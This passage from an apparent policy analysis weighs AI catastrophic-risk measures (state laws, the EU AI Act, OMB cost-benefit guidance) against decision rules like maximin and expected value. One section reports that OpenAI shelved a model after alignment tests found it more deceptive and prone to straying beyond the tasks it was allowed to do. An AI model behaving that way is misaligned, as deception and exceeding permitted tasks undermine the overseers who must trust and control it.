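| International halt with an off switch | Countries can enforce a halt, and weaker measures would often fail | Maxipok; expected value if danger is likely enough; maximin only if the halt rules out extinction and anything worse |
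| Licensing or staged deployment | Tests find lethal systems in time, and safeguards contain them | A limit on acceptable risk; expected value; minimax regret if the safeguards are certain to work |
| Resilience without restrictions | People can recover from the harm AI does | Robust decision making; expected value; maximin if the recovery is good enough |
| Open competition with light rules | Catastrophe is very unlikely, or restraint would only help a rival | Expected value; minimax regret if the lost benefits are large enough; maximin if a rival's victory is worse than extinction |

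Expected value appears in every row because its recommendation depends on the probabilities and payoffs. Maximin uses no probabilities, but it appears in three of the four rows because its recommendation depends on which outcomes people list as possible.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

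No official has to approve a model before a company releases it, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. A company could comply with a framework that accepted a 1% chance of extinction if it published the framework honestly and followed it. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold makes sense for collecting warnings, but the law doesn't treat extinction separately.

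SB 53 therefore mainly gathers information and holds companies to their own promises. Such information can be valuable to a government that weighs outcomes by probability. If extinction scores −950 and the probability of danger is 3%, Licensing is the best policy, with an expected value of 78.5. A government that could learn for certain whether the technology was dangerous would choose Halt if it was and Open development if it wasn't. It would average 98.2, so the information would be worth almost 20. Incident reports would provide only part of that information, and they help only if the first serious incident is survivable and somebody acts on the report.

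New York's RAISE Act has the same basic design as California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from January 1, 2027, developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The ban would have set a limit on acceptable risk, though a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

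Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors can find problems that a company would rather not report. But an annual audit is more likely to catch slow failures than sudden ones, and a clean audit doesn't rule out the worst case.

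The Progressive complains that laws like California's and New York's provide for continuing oversight but leave the country without emergency institutions or a plan for a crisis. This criticism is fair from someone who wants an off switch, because officials might learn from the state laws that they need one, but the laws don't provide it.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Since August 2025, these providers have had to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

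Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

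Of these four laws, the AI Act comes closest to ruling out an unacceptable outcome, because an authority can order a model off the market. But the companies that follow the code propose their own criteria for what is acceptable, and the Commission has to recognise a danger before it can intervene. Its power also covers only the European market, so withdrawing a model would protect Europeans from fraud or bad medical advice, but not from a system in a Texas data centre that could kill everyone.

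None of the four laws guarantees a minimum outcome, so a government following maximin could not be satisfied with them if it considered extinction possible. A government minimising expected harm might be satisfied with them, at least for now, if it thought the danger was small or expected to learn more before the danger grew. Legislators have not said that they used either rule, and many probably supported whatever a majority would pass.

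### A company's own thresholds

Company thresholds can be stricter than the law. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

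OpenAI seems to have applied a limit on acceptable risk, since it held back a release that promised revenue because the model failed a standard. But a company deciding by expected profit could have made the same choice, because releasing a deceptive model might drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Outsiders could infer more about OpenAI's rule if they knew how much revenue it had given up and how dangerous it thought the model was.

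OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 for further work is closer to the Wait option than to what maximin recommends. Someone who wanted to exclude any chance of a lethal system would have stopped work on more capable models, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If GPT-6.1 was safe after all, the public lost little, because they went without it for only a short time.

The case also shows that a release threshold cannot prevent a disaster during training. The threshold protected the public from a flawed product, but OpenAI had already built the model when its tests found the problem. The company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 partly addresses this. It requires safeguards before release for a model whose abilities could lead to severe harm, and also during development for one that could create unprecedented new routes to such harm.

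Under the same framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. This is reasonable if a second system would add little to the danger the competitor has already created. But if every company reserves the same right, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, so the requirements can't guarantee a limit on how bad the worst case could be.

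### What American agencies do when they lack numbers

Federal agencies, unlike most legislators and companies, have written instructions for comparing uncertain outcomes. These are in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed that the circular also cover catastrophic and existential risks. He wanted agencies to start with a quantified cost-benefit analysis, then make a convincing case in words for any policy whose justification depended on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

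He rejected maximin for much the same reasons as its other critics. If there were a 0.001% chance that trials of a heart drug had missed a serious long-term danger, a regulator following maximin would have to refuse the drug, even if it would probably save thousands of lives. The rule also wouldn't help the regulator choose between measures in a pandemic, when every measure leaves some chance of the worst case.

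Phillips-Robins also denies, as Savage did, that policymakers ever face deep uncertainty. In his view, an official who does nothing about a danger has still bet that acting isn't worthwhile, so agencies are already using probabilities and should try to use better ones.

But we can infer less from a choice than he suggests. In the original example, an official who picks Licensing might estimate the danger at anywhere between 40% and 80%, or might have followed minimax regret without considering probabilities.

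He has a better answer to fanaticism, the problem of imagined disasters outweighing everything else. An agency should combine the claimed benefit of a programme with what it knows about similar programmes, and give the claim less weight the less precise it is. Suppose the true benefits of such programmes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone claims a benefit of X, and the estimate has a standard error of s, the best combined estimate is

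X / (1 + s²).

If the error is as large as the claim, this becomes X / (1 + X²). A claimed benefit of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so more extravagant claims count for less. But the calculation assumes that extreme benefits are as rare as a bell curve implies. Phillips-Robins himself notes that deaths from pandemics have a fat-tailed distribution, in which the worst few pandemics kill more people than all the others combined. Programmes to prevent pandemics might have fat-tailed benefits too, which would give the agency less reason to dismiss a very large claim.

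His other proposals deal with dangers that agencies never analyse. Circular A-4 applies only when an agency proposes a regulation, so an agency that ignores a risk doesn't have to explain why. He suggested that each relevant agency keep a register of extreme risks and send the White House an annual plan, with experts' estimates of how likely each risk is and ideas for reducing it.

OMB published a draft revision of the circular in April 2023 and the final version that November (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). LawAI, which had published Phillips-Robins's paper, asked OMB to include catastrophic and existential risks, even those far in the future. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025), and OMB did so in February. EDGI's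 *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that the law requires peer review of such guidance, and that nobody had called for a review almost ten months later.

The 2003 circular covers uncertainty but has no separate procedure for human extinction. Agencies should normally assume that society is neutral towards risk, which means comparing expected values, and must explain any other assumption. If a regulation would have economic effects of more than $1 billion a year, they must analyse the uncertainty with probabilities. If the science is too uncertain for that, they may describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The circular doesn't tell them to choose the policy with the best worst case.

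For effects that an agency can't quantify, the 2003 version recommends a break-even analysis. Officials ask how large the missing benefit would have to be for the regulation to be worth its cost. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost $10 billion in total. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. Ignoring discounting, the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by

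$10 billion / $600 trillion ≈ 0.0017%,

or about one in 60,000. The agency would not need to know the whole risk of extinction, but it would have to argue that the rule could reduce it by at least that much. Opponents could dispute both this and Posner's figure.

Discounting makes the case harder to make when the danger is distant. The 2003 circular sets agencies' discount rates at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 50 years is worth about $370 million today at 2%, but only $34 million at 7%. Agencies may also use a lower rate when a policy affects future generations. The choice of rate matters much less for a danger expected within a few years.

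The same executive order requires an agency that proposes a new regulation, even one whose benefits exceed its costs, to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and to offset the new regulation's cost with savings from repeals. The new regulation's benefits don't count toward this offset, even if they include preventing a catastrophe. OMB can grant waivers for emergencies, and the order's exemption for regulations related to national security might cover some rules for advanced AI.
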